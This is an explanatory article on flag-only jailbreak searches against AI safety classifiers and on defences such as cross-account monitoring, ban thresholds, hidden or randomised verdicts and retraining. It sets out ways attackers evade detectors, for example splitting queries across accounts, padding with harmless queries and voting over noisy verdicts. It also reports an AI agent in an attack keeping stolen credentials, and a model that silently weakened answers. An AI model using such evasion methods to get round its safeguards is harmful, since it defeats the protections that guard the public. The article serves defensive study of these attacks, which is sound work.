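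The figures of six hours and 660,000 queries can't be compared directly, because the safeguards covered different subjects and belonged to different models, and the six hours came after years of practice. AISI says its team has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. An attacker without that experience might take much longer, or fail. In Anthropic's public challenge in 2025, hundreds of people found only one universal jailbreak in a week.

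BPJ took months to develop, but once the software exists, each new search costs a few hundred dollars and needs little human work. By comparison, an expert who writes jailbreaks by hand has to put in more hours whenever the model's developer fixes the last one.

Providers may find manual attacks harder to notice. Someone who typed a new query every ten seconds for six hours would send 2,160 queries, about 0.3% of the number BPJ used against Constitutional Classifiers. A defence that relies on counting flags could therefore stop BPJ but miss a skilled person working by hand.

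Developers now run large automated searches for weaknesses in their own safeguards. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that it will keep searching while the model is in use, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. Developers have an advantage over outsiders in these searches because they can see the classifier's scores and don't have to worry about bans.

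### The decision to publish part of the method

Davies and colleagues published the general idea but withheld the code, the human-written jailbreaks, the attack strings that work on deployed systems, and several improvements that make the search faster and more stable. To see whether withholding these would slow people down, they watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and found that the engineers needed substantial further research and development.

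The authors argue for publishing BPJ because it exploits general properties of classifiers, so anyone who relies on a classifier needs to know about it, whereas a company can fix a single jailbreak privately. They also think the idea is natural enough for capable attackers to be exploring it already. Finally, they argue that defenders can act now on the remedy they recommend, which is to monitor patterns across many interactions.

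The first argument also supports the opposite decision, because if companies can't easily fix the weakness, attackers can use what they learn from the paper for a long time. It is plausible that others were already working on the idea, but outsiders can't check this. Several weeks of a skilled researcher's time is a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a small one for a government or a well-funded criminal group, especially since the first team to succeed could share its results.

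Still, full secrecy would have left other developers with a false picture of their defences. Before this work, a company whose classifier had survived thousands of hours of human testing and every known automated attack could reasonably have believed that flags alone gave an attacker too little information to succeed. The warning would not have been convincing without evidence from deployed systems. Early disclosure gave the two companies involved some time to respond, although the paper described their mitigation work as still under way.

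Because the details are withheld, outsiders can't repeat the tests on Claude and GPT-5 and must rely on AISI and the companies for the most important results. The paper does include the classifier's instructions and the five questions used in the GPT-4.1-nano experiment, so outsiders can repeat that experiment in outline.

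## Detecting the search across many queries

A provider can infer little from a single flagged query, because a student, a novelist or an attacker could have sent it. Thousands of nearly identical flagged queries have fewer innocent explanations. The search against Constitutional Classifiers took 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the provider could have looked for this pattern and stopped the search.

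AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. Banning an account for repeated flags is a simple form of it.

### Why flags matter more than queries

Most research on label-only attacks counts every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the attacker's main expense. An unflagged query costs a small fee or nothing, but a flagged one can lead the provider to slow down, suspend or close the account. They write the total cost as

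$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number of flagged ones, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flag.

One estimate is that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as an unflagged one. This is an educated guess based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album.

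Existing attacks triggered many flags in tests on an image classifier, where a query counted as flagged if the classifier still gave the image its original label. HopSkipJump triggered 953 flags in 1,752 queries (54%), and the Boundary Attack triggered 3,843 in 4,555 (84%). A high share is hard to avoid, because an attacker who chooses the most informative queries should expect about half of them to be flagged.

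Attackers can sometimes reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Bisection locates an image classifier's boundary to about one part in 1,000 with ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving towards the boundary from the unflagged side in steps of that size could take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some versions needed over 350 times as many unflagged queries.

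Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the modified attack needed 311, with 79 flagged. If an account is lost after seven flags, the modified attack uses up 12 accounts instead of 25. The reduction in flags may be smaller for text, which has no smooth path between two queries. But a provider that records only flagged queries would miss most of the queries such an attacker makes, so it should also record unflagged ones.

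The tests limited even the modified attacks to 1,000 flags per image, because the researchers thought attacks that triggered more were unlikely to work against any system that monitors queries. The search against Constitutional Classifiers triggered 330,000 flags if the classifier flagged half of its queries.

### How a stateful detector works

A stateful detector remembers earlier queries and uses them to judge new ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one for image classifiers. (This is a different Chen from the one who developed HopSkipJump.)

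The detector first uses a neural network called an encoder to convert each image into a short list of numbers. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar lists to two versions of the same picture and different lists to different pictures. Comparing pixels directly would work badly because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixels at once, so the shifted picture would look new to the detector. The lists also take up less storage than the images, and Chen and colleagues note that keeping users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk.

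The detector stores each user's lists for a limited time, or up to a limited number. When a new image $x$ arrives, it finds the $k$ stored images nearest to it and averages their distances:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the nearest stored images. If $D(x)$ is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

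Suppose $k$ is 3 and the threshold is 1. An honest user's new photo might be at distances 4, 5 and 6 from the nearest stored ones, for an average of 5. If the user uploads an old photo again, the distances might be 0, 4 and 5, and the average of 3 is still well above the threshold. An attacker's latest small alteration might be at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.2, which sets off the alarm.

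After an alarm, the provider can close the account and delete its stored queries. Chen and colleagues measure the strength of the defence by how many times the detector catches an attack before the attack succeeds, since the attacker needs a new account each time. They assume that opening each account requires something such as a fee or a valid credit card or phone number.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would cause an alarm. At that rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and the system can ban a user after the first alarm. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. In estimating the 0.1% rate, they also assume that ordinary images arrive in random order, but real people often upload several photos of the same thing.

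The detector can't catch someone who develops an attack elsewhere, for instance on a substitute model, and sends only the finished version.

### Linking queries from different accounts

This detector compares each query only with the same user's earlier queries, so an attacker can evade it by spreading a search over many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this weakness by comparing each image with recent images from all users.

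Blacklight first rounds the pixel values, which removes many small changes. It then cuts the image into short stretches of pixels and hashes each one, producing a code that is impractical to reverse. A sample of these codes serves as the image's fingerprint. Altering one part of an image changes only the codes for that part, so two versions of an image share most of their codes. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with any stored one, Blacklight treats the query as part of an attack. A lookup takes about the same time however many queries are stored.

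In tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. The Boundary Attack, which starts from a different picture, took longer to detect, but still fewer than 40 queries on average.

An attacker who is detected early may be able to open a new account and continue from the same point, so Li and colleagues also measured what share of an attack's queries each detector recognised. Blacklight recognised over 90% for every attack except the Boundary Attack. The 2019 detector recognised less than 2%, partly because it clears its memory after each alarm. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight recognised, no attack succeeded. With the 2019 detector, 78% to 100% of attacks by persistent attackers succeeded.

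Blacklight works only on images, and Li and colleagues left text to later research. A version for text would have to link queries that share most of their wording, but honest customers send many of those too. A company's support chatbot, for example, may attach the same long instructions to every customer's question. A text detector would probably have to combine similarity with other signs, above all an unusually high share of flagged queries, since a support chatbot's queries should rarely be flagged.

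### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A detector that treats only near-identical queries as related will miss attackers who make larger changes between queries, but linking less similar queries raises more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

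In the simplest version of their model, each query is a point on a line, and the detector links two queries if they round to the same whole number. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to an earlier query. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of detecting the new query is at most

$$1 - 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right](1 - \alpha).$$

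| Spread of the attacker's queries ($\beta$) | Highest possible detection rate with 0.1% false alarms | With 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 44.5% |

In this example, accepting a hundred times as many false alarms raises the limit only slightly, while the spread of the attacker's queries affects it much more. For real images, with thousands of pixels, the published version of this formula gives a limit so close to 100% that it rules out almost nothing.

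Better evidence comes from experiments in which Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector on samples from two large image collections. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and wider noise made this trade-off worse. But spreading queries out also hurts the attacker. HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's direction, for instance, becomes less reliable as its test moves get larger.

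Attackers who adapted to the early detectors weakened them considerably. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe several attacks designed to evade similarity-based detectors, including a simple one of their own against Blacklight. A provider can respond by linking queries that are less similar, but this brings back the false alarms.

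#### Using the order of the results

Lee and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by also looking at the order of the classifier's results. In a search, the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the results are related over time. Stills from a security camera may look nearly identical, but the classifier's results don't affect which still comes next.

Their detector first picks out groups of similar queries, using randomness that the attacker can't see, and then checks whether the results within each group are related in this way. It uses the classifier's scores rather than its verdicts. This still works when users learn only whether a query was flagged, because the provider can still see the scores.

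In their tests, their detector caught up to 100% of the attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the harmless ones. They report that an existing detector caught 97% and wrongly flagged 42%. Their detector also withstood one of the adaptive attacks. But Chen et al. and Li et al. had also reported that their detectors withstood adaptive attackers, and later attackers got past Li et al.'s detector, Blacklight.

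A 6% false-alarm rate is also too high for automatic bans. Suppose one in 10,000 groups of similar queries comes from an attacker. Among a million groups, the detector would catch all 100 attacks but flag about 60,000 harmless groups, so only about one alarm in 600 would be real. The alarms would be more useful for choosing which accounts to examine with a slower, more accurate method.

Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier detector that looks for accounts with many queries near the decision boundary. It seems well suited to BPJ, which seeks out boundary points. But an attacker can split queries among several accounts, and one who can place queries near the boundary may already be close to success. The detector could also flag some honest users, such as biologists, who ask many questions that score near the threshold.

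### Banning accounts for repeated flags

The simplest batch-level rule is to count each account's flags and ban the account when the count reaches a limit. This doesn't require measuring how similar the queries are. The following calculations are illustrative because neither providers' limits nor the share of flagged queries in AISI's search is public.

#### The attacker's accounts

Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and the provider bans an account at its fifth flag. The search then needs

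$$\frac{330{,}000}{5} = 66{,}000 \text{ accounts,}$$

each of which lasts about ten queries. At $1 each, the accounts would cost $66,000, or 200 times the query fees. If the classifier flagged only 5% of the queries, the attacker would still need 6,600 accounts.

An attacker could try to make each account look more normal by adding harmless queries. Lowering the share of flagged queries to 1% would take 33 million queries in total and cost about $16,500. Lowering it to 0.05% would take 660 million queries and cost about $330,000. Neither would reduce the number of accounts needed, because the number of flags stays the same.

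#### Wrongful bans

Now suppose an honest user sends 1,000 queries a month, and the classifier wrongly flags each one with a probability of 0.05%. That is about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused. The user can expect 0.5 flags a month. If flags occur independently, the chance of five or more is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2} + \frac{0.5^3}{6} + \frac{0.5^4}{24}\right) \approx 0.00017.$$

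Among a million such users, the provider would wrongly ban about 170 each month.

This assumes the count resets every month. If flags never expired, the same user could expect six flags in a year and would have a 71% chance of reaching five. Keeping flags longer helps catch attackers who spread out their queries, but the limit has to rise as well.

The calculation also assumes that all users are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but wrong flags are concentrated among people who work on subjects close to the forbidden ones. Suppose 1% of users are biologists and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of their queries, while the average over all users stays at 0.05%. A biologist who sends 1,000 queries a month can expect ten flags and has a 97% chance of being banned. The provider would now wrongly ban about 9,800 of a million users each month, nearly all of them biologists.

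| Flags that trigger a ban | Accounts the attacker needs | Wrongful bans per million users a month, equal risk | Wrongful bans, flags concentrated among biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110,000 | 14,400 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 66,000 | 170 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 33,000 | fewer than 1 | 5,400 |
| 20 | 16,500 | fewer than 1 | 33 |

A limit of ten flags would ban over half of the biologists every month, though a provider that relied on the average rate would expect it to ban almost none. A limit of 20 avoids nearly all of these bans and still forces the attacker to find 16,500 accounts. The provider can be this lenient because the search triggers so many flags.

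Flags may also cluster in time. A biologist whose question is wrongly flagged will probably reword it and try again, and the resulting run of similar, flagged queries looks like the start of an attacker's search.

A provider can also look at how quickly flags build up. In the illustration, half of the attacker's queries are flagged from the start. The chance of getting two or more flags in the first ten queries would be about one in 90,000 for an ordinary user with a 0.05% risk of a flag per query, and about one in 230 for a biologist with a 1% risk. A wave of new accounts with two early flags each would therefore be suspicious long before any of them reached 20 flags.

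### Shared and stolen accounts

Some companies build products on a language model and send all their customers' queries through one account. If such a reseller had 10,000 users, each sending 1,000 queries a month, it would get about 5,000 wrong flags a month at the 0.05% rate. A limit of 20 flags would shut it down within a few hours.

A full search would still stand out, because 330,000 extra flags would raise the reseller's monthly total from 5,000 to 335,000. But the provider couldn't ban the reseller's account without cutting off all 10,000 users. It would need the reseller either to attach an identifier to each user's queries or to find and remove the attacker.

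Stolen accounts pose a different problem because they come with a record of normal use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen misuse of stolen business credentials. Each request made with a stolen key can look ordinary, so the provider has to look for changes in the account's behaviour over time.

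Attackers already spread other kinds of misuse over many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which an operation targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, passed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

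### Customers who want no data kept

A provider can compare a new query with earlier ones only if somebody has kept a record of them. Many banks, law firms and hospitals had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider checks each prompt and response and then discards it. Under these agreements, the provider could still count flags but would have no text to compare.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the policy to be unpopular and saw a real risk to its business if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic says it records all access to the data in a log that reviewers can't alter, and deletes the data after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged it or the law requires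 the company to keep it.

Help Net Security reports that many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Giving their data to another company would have meant notifying customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. It also notes that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but hadn't explained why that period should be 30 days.

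Linking queries over 30 days would probably be enough to detect a search like AISI's. The search against GPT-5 took two days at most. An attacker who spread 660,000 queries evenly over a year would still send about 54,000 in any 30-day period. Queries sent more than 30 days apart would not be linked, but the developer would have time to retrain the classifier before such a slow search finished.

#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

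Anthropic responded to the objections with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored data into cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic announced EFS in September 2026 and released a public test version on 23 November. More than 100 customers helped develop it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

The customer still has to keep prompts and responses from the most capable models for 30 days, but holds the encryption keys and sets the access rules. According to Metz, the cloud service uses Anthropic's software to run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If a scan finds any, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert. Anthropic can't see the data, and the customer decides how to respond.

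The alert is a "Safety Case", which Pogorelec reports contains no prompts or responses. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's own staff can't directly open the stored conversations either, because the records are in a protected format. Coverage applies to requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but doesn't automatically extend to data stored by some other features, such as uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

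EFS seems most useful when the customer is a victim, such as when someone has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing its account. It gives less protection if the customer is the attacker, since the customer decides what to do about an alert. Anthropic would still know that an alert had occurred, and it offers EFS only to organisations it considers eligible.

Dividing the data among customers may also make it harder to link accounts. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its systems. If an attacker split a search evenly across stolen keys from 50 companies, each company's store would hold only a fiftieth of it. Someone would have to link the 50 alerts without comparing the conversations. Neither Metz nor Pogorelec gives figures for how often EFS catches an attack or raises a false alarm.

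OpenAI is developing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

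### Monitoring within one conversation

Some monitors look for patterns within a single conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested one on 6,000 conversations with six open models running on a local computer, and the monitor performed poorly. In each conversation, an attacker split a harmful request into four messages that each looked harmless alone.

After each message, the monitor updated a running total:

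$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is positive if message $i$ looks more like part of a harmful conversation and negative if it looks more like part of a harmless one. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Statisticians call this rule CUSUM, and it is the fastest way to detect a change, in a certain worst-case sense, if the evidence really does point upwards once the change begins.

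The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations where the attack succeeded (12%) and in 523 of the 3,474 where it failed (15%), so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack worked. The original monitoring method's designers reported a 93% success rate on their own test, but Pratap and colleagues used different attacks and chose the CUSUM rule themselves.

This task differs from detecting a flag-only search. The monitor had four messages to work with, each written to look harmless, so there was little evidence to add up. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no search took place. An attacker who uses flags to guide a search has to leave evidence, because the search needs flagged queries to learn where the boundary is.

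The same rule should work much better on flags. Suppose it compares an attacker with a 50% flag rate to an ordinary user with a 0.05% flag rate. Each flag then adds $\ln(0.5/0.0005) \approx 6.9$ to the total, and each unflagged query subtracts about 0.7. The attacker's total rises by about 3.1 per query on average, so it would pass a limit of 20 after roughly seven queries. The total for a biologist with a 1% flag rate would fall by about 0.6 per query on average and keep returning to zero. But three flags in a row add 20.7, so a biologist who reworded a wrongly flagged question twice and was flagged both times would also set off the alarm.

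## Withholding, delaying or randomising the flag

Counting flags makes a search harder, but each flag still helps the attacker choose the next query. A provider could instead try to make the feedback less useful. Anthropic's refusals currently come with a policy area and a short explanation, and removing these would leave the attacker with a single bit per query. Going below one bit is more difficult, because an immediate block reveals that the query was flagged.

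If the provider blocks an answer without sending a notice, the attacker still sees that the answer is missing, whether they get an error message, no reply or a change of subject. The provider can either make the block harder to detect or let the answer through and check it afterwards.

Some guards already hide intermediate verdicts from users, such as the first classifier's verdict in Anthropic's two-stage cascade. An attacker could still learn something about that verdict if the second check noticeably slowed the reply, much as small timing differences revealed the result of the padding check in the Lucky Thirteen attack.

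### Checks after the reply

If a check runs after the reply and its result stays secret, an attacker has nothing to guide a search. But the check can't stop a harmful answer that the user has already received.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a check of this kind, called self-assessment, which had been running since June. Business Today reports that the system asks Claude to judge the safety of a conversation immediately after each reply. The assessment can include a reason for the flag, a type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused. Users never see the assessment, which Anthropic uses to select conversations for further investigation. It doesn't block anything, because separate classifiers do that.

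On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a classifier using more compute had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations it missed, including successful jailbreaks.

A 1% false-positive rate would be unacceptable if flags visibly blocked users, since it is 20 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused. It is more tolerable when users never notice the mistake, but someone still has to review the flagged conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct.

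According to ABP Live, a Hindi news site, the self-assessment check uses about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs. In August, it flagged over 100,000 cases of child abuse material from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. The check stopped none of these, although other safeguards may have.

Self-assessment did worse against people trying to evade it. ABP Live reports that attackers got past it 54% of the time in an internal cybersecurity test where it was the only safeguard. That was much better than no protection but weaker than real-time blocking. The 54% can't be compared directly with the 78%, which comes from a different task, and it doesn't show how self-assessment would perform against BPJ.

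Even a check that misses 54% of attacks could catch someone who uses a jailbreak repeatedly. If each use had an independent 46% chance of being caught, ten uses would all go unnoticed only about 0.2% of the time. In practice the results probably aren't independent, because a jailbreak that gets past the check once may get past it every time. The check's advantage over a visible classifier is that its verdicts are hidden, so an attacker can't use them to improve the jailbreak.

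Another risk is that monitors mainly catch requests the main model would have refused anyway, as the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) claims. Self-assessment records whether Claude refused, so Anthropic could calculate a separate detection rate for the requests Claude answered. That rate would be a better measure of protection against jailbreaks than the overall 78%.

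A provider can also check conversations long after they end, though by then it is too late to withhold the answers. When Anthropic discovered that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractor platforms, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan every message people had sent there during the affected period. The Next Web reports that the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

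### Delayed verdicts

A provider can't delay a block without delaying the reply. Suppose a search runs in 1,000 rounds, and the attacker needs the results of each round to plan the next. If each round takes one second, the search takes about 17 minutes. If the provider holds every reply for an hour, the search takes about six weeks, and with a one-day delay, almost three years. The number of rounds in AISI's search isn't public, so these times are only illustrative.

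The attacker could partly compensate by sending more queries in each round. Chat users would not accept an hour's wait, but customers who submit large batches of work might.

Delaying only the consequences is more practical. If a hidden check leads to a ban a day later, an attacker who has sent 1,000 queries from that account learns only that some of them were flagged, not which ones, so they can't use the ban to compare two similar versions of an attack. The provider has to accept that the attacker may get harmful answers before the ban.

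Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also produces delayed alerts. Pogorelec reports that a customer's security team can retrieve them through an API or send them to its existing security software. An employee misusing the customer's account would usually not see them. If the customer itself were the attacker, it would get the alerts, but late and without the prompts or responses.

### Random verdicts

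A provider could also make some verdicts wrong on purpose. Suppose a query would normally pass with probability $p$, and the provider reverses each verdict with probability $e$. The attacker then sees a pass with probability

$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

A small gain in attack strength now changes the observed pass rate by only $1-2e$ times as much as before. Near the decision boundary, where $p$ is about 0.5, the variance of each result stays at about 0.25. Fisher information depends on the square of the signal, so it falls by a factor of $(1-2e)^2$. To measure the gain equally well, the attacker needs

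$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many queries. Far from the boundary, the increase is much larger, because accidental passes greatly outnumber real ones. The table compares the two cases for very small gains in strength.

| Share of verdicts reversed ($e$) | Increase in queries at a 50% pass rate | Increase at a 0.1% pass rate | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 11 times | about 1% |
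| 10% | 1.6 times | 140 times | about 10% |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 450 times | about 20% |
| 40% | 25 times | 6,000 times | about 40% |

An attacker who uses boundary points therefore avoids most of the effect of the noise. If all 660,000 queries in AISI's search had been near the boundary, reversing 10% of the verdicts would have raised the total to about a million and the fees from $330 to about $520. Reversing 40% would have raised the fees to about $8,250. The extra queries would also have triggered more flags and used up more accounts.

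Randomly reversing verdicts would harm innocent users far more than the attacker. Reversing 10% of verdicts would block about one innocent request in ten, roughly 200 times the 0.05% rate.

The reversals would also release harmful answers. At 10%, an attacker could send a plainly forbidden question again and again, and on average the classifier would let it through once in ten tries. A provider would have to reverse only passes and never flags. That would make the noise much weaker as a defence, because every pass the attacker saw would be genuine. Near the boundary, the number of queries would grow by a factor of

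$$\frac{1+e}{1-e},$$

which is only 1.2 when the provider turns 10% of passes into flags and 2.3 when it turns 40% of them into flags. Innocent users would lose just as many requests as before.

If the provider chooses independently each time whether to reverse a verdict, an attacker can weaken the noise further by repeating a query and taking the majority verdict. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. The provider could prevent this by deriving each reversal from the text and a secret key, so that identical queries always get the same verdict. The attacker would then have to average over different wordings or test cases.

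#### Randomness near the threshold

Limiting the randomness to scores near the threshold would spare most innocent users. But it can also help the attacker, because the chance of passing then varies with the score. Suppose two versions of an attack score 0.58 and 0.56. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both every time. If the provider instead picks a new threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 for each query, the first passes 10% of the time and the second 20%. About 200 queries with each version would usually be enough to show which is better.

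Choosing at random between two similar classifiers, one of the ideas in Anthropic's preliminary findings, has a related weakness. An attempt that fools only one of them passes about half the time, so the attacker can tell the attack is making progress. Running both classifiers on every query and blocking whatever either one flags would stop such an attempt every time, but it would need more computation and probably flag more innocent requests.

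No public test has measured how BPJ performs against random verdicts. The calculation suggests that moderate noise would slow the search without stopping it, but noise could do more damage than that if early mistakes sent the search in the wrong direction.

### A silent switch to a weaker model

A provider can also answer a flagged request with a weaker model without telling the user. The attacker then has to judge from the reply whether the switch happened. Misjudging one reply in ten has the same effect on the search as reversing 10% of verdicts, so the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many queries near the boundary. If the two models' replies are so alike that the attacker misjudges 40% of them, the attacker needs 25 times as many. But when the replies are that similar, the weaker model may be giving nearly as much harmful help.

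Reading replies also costs more than noting flags. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* gives a list price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so 660,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost $16,500, which is 50 times what AISI paid for its search. Unlike random verdicts, a silent switch affects only users whom the classifier flags, but those it flags by mistake get a worse answer without knowing it.

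#### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic planned something similar for requests about developing frontier (the most capable) language models, including work such as designing specialised AI chips or building systems that train a model across many computers. Fable 5 would have kept answering, but less well. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), lists prompt changes, adjustments to the model's internal activations and light retraining as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

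Fable 5's other restrictions were visible. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the user learned that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered instead. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement described these restrictions but left out the hidden one, which appeared only in the system card.

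Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic defended the secrecy by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which would let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

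This argument fits how flag-only attacks work. When attackers can test where a boundary lies, the provider needs a safety margin, which also blocks harmless requests. Making the boundary harder to find lets the provider place it closer to the requests it wants to stop.

Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer measure the model properly, because a poor result might come from the hidden restriction. mkotlikov added that users would pay full price for a deliberately weakened answer.

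The restriction could also affect a few users heavily, even though its overall share of traffic is low. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. A research group among them could waste weeks looking for faults in its own work. If the switch were visible, the group could reword the request, complain or use another model, and its complaints would help Anthropic find false positives.

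Some critics opposed the restriction itself. In a follow-up report by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier work and let everyone else have access.

Anthropic announced the model on 9 June and ended the secrecy late the next day. Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as requests in the other flagged categories already did. The company apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

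The case doesn't settle whether a provider should ever silently weaken answers about weapons. The harm from faster AI development is more disputed than the harm from a biological weapon, and critics had more reason to be suspicious because the restriction also hindered Anthropic's competitors. But the objection about trust applies to biology too. A pharmacologist who gets a silently weakened answer about a drug dose could act on it, while a visible switch would at least warn them to check the answer.

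### Frequent retraining

Retraining the classifier leaves the flag visible but can make what an attacker learned from earlier flags outdated. When the decision boundary moves, points on the old boundary may lie far from the new boundary, and attacks that used to pass may fail. Anthropic tells users that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience.

The new version has to arrive before the attacker finishes, or soon afterwards. Anthropic's bug bounties for its biological weapons classifiers ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026 and covered three generations of deployed classifiers. If the three had followed each other at equal intervals over that period, each would have lasted about 48 days. AISI's search against GPT-5 took two days at most.

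If a classifier were updated every 48 days, an attacker who needed two days to break each version would have a working jailbreak for the other 46, or 96% of the time, even if each update erased all earlier progress. Weekly updates would reduce this to 71%. Updates every two days would leave no time to use the jailbreak, but each new version needs testing for false positives and new weaknesses. An update may also erase only part of the attacker's progress, since classifiers trained on similar data can share weaknesses.

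Anthropic's automated red-teaming shows how quickly a search can keep up. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human bounty submission in 23 of 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three classifiers, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks to months. Outsiders might be slower because they lack a developer's advantages. The developer can also use such a system to find weaknesses in a new classifier before releasing it.

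Retraining helps most when other defences have already slowed the search. If bans forced an attacker to spread 660,000 queries over a year, a provider that retrained every 48 days would replace the classifier seven times before the search finished.

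## Testing and reporting robustness to flag-only search

Anthropic's classifiers withstood attacks for the first five days of its public challenge in 2025 but not for the whole week. A claim that a classifier withstands flag-only search therefore means little without a description of the attackers' resources, including time.

### What a claim should specify

Testers should state exactly what the attackers could see. An attacker who sees only flags has a harder task than one who also sees a policy category, the timing of each refusal or part of an answer. The public challenge used an automatic grader, so its results don't show how participants would have done with flags alone.

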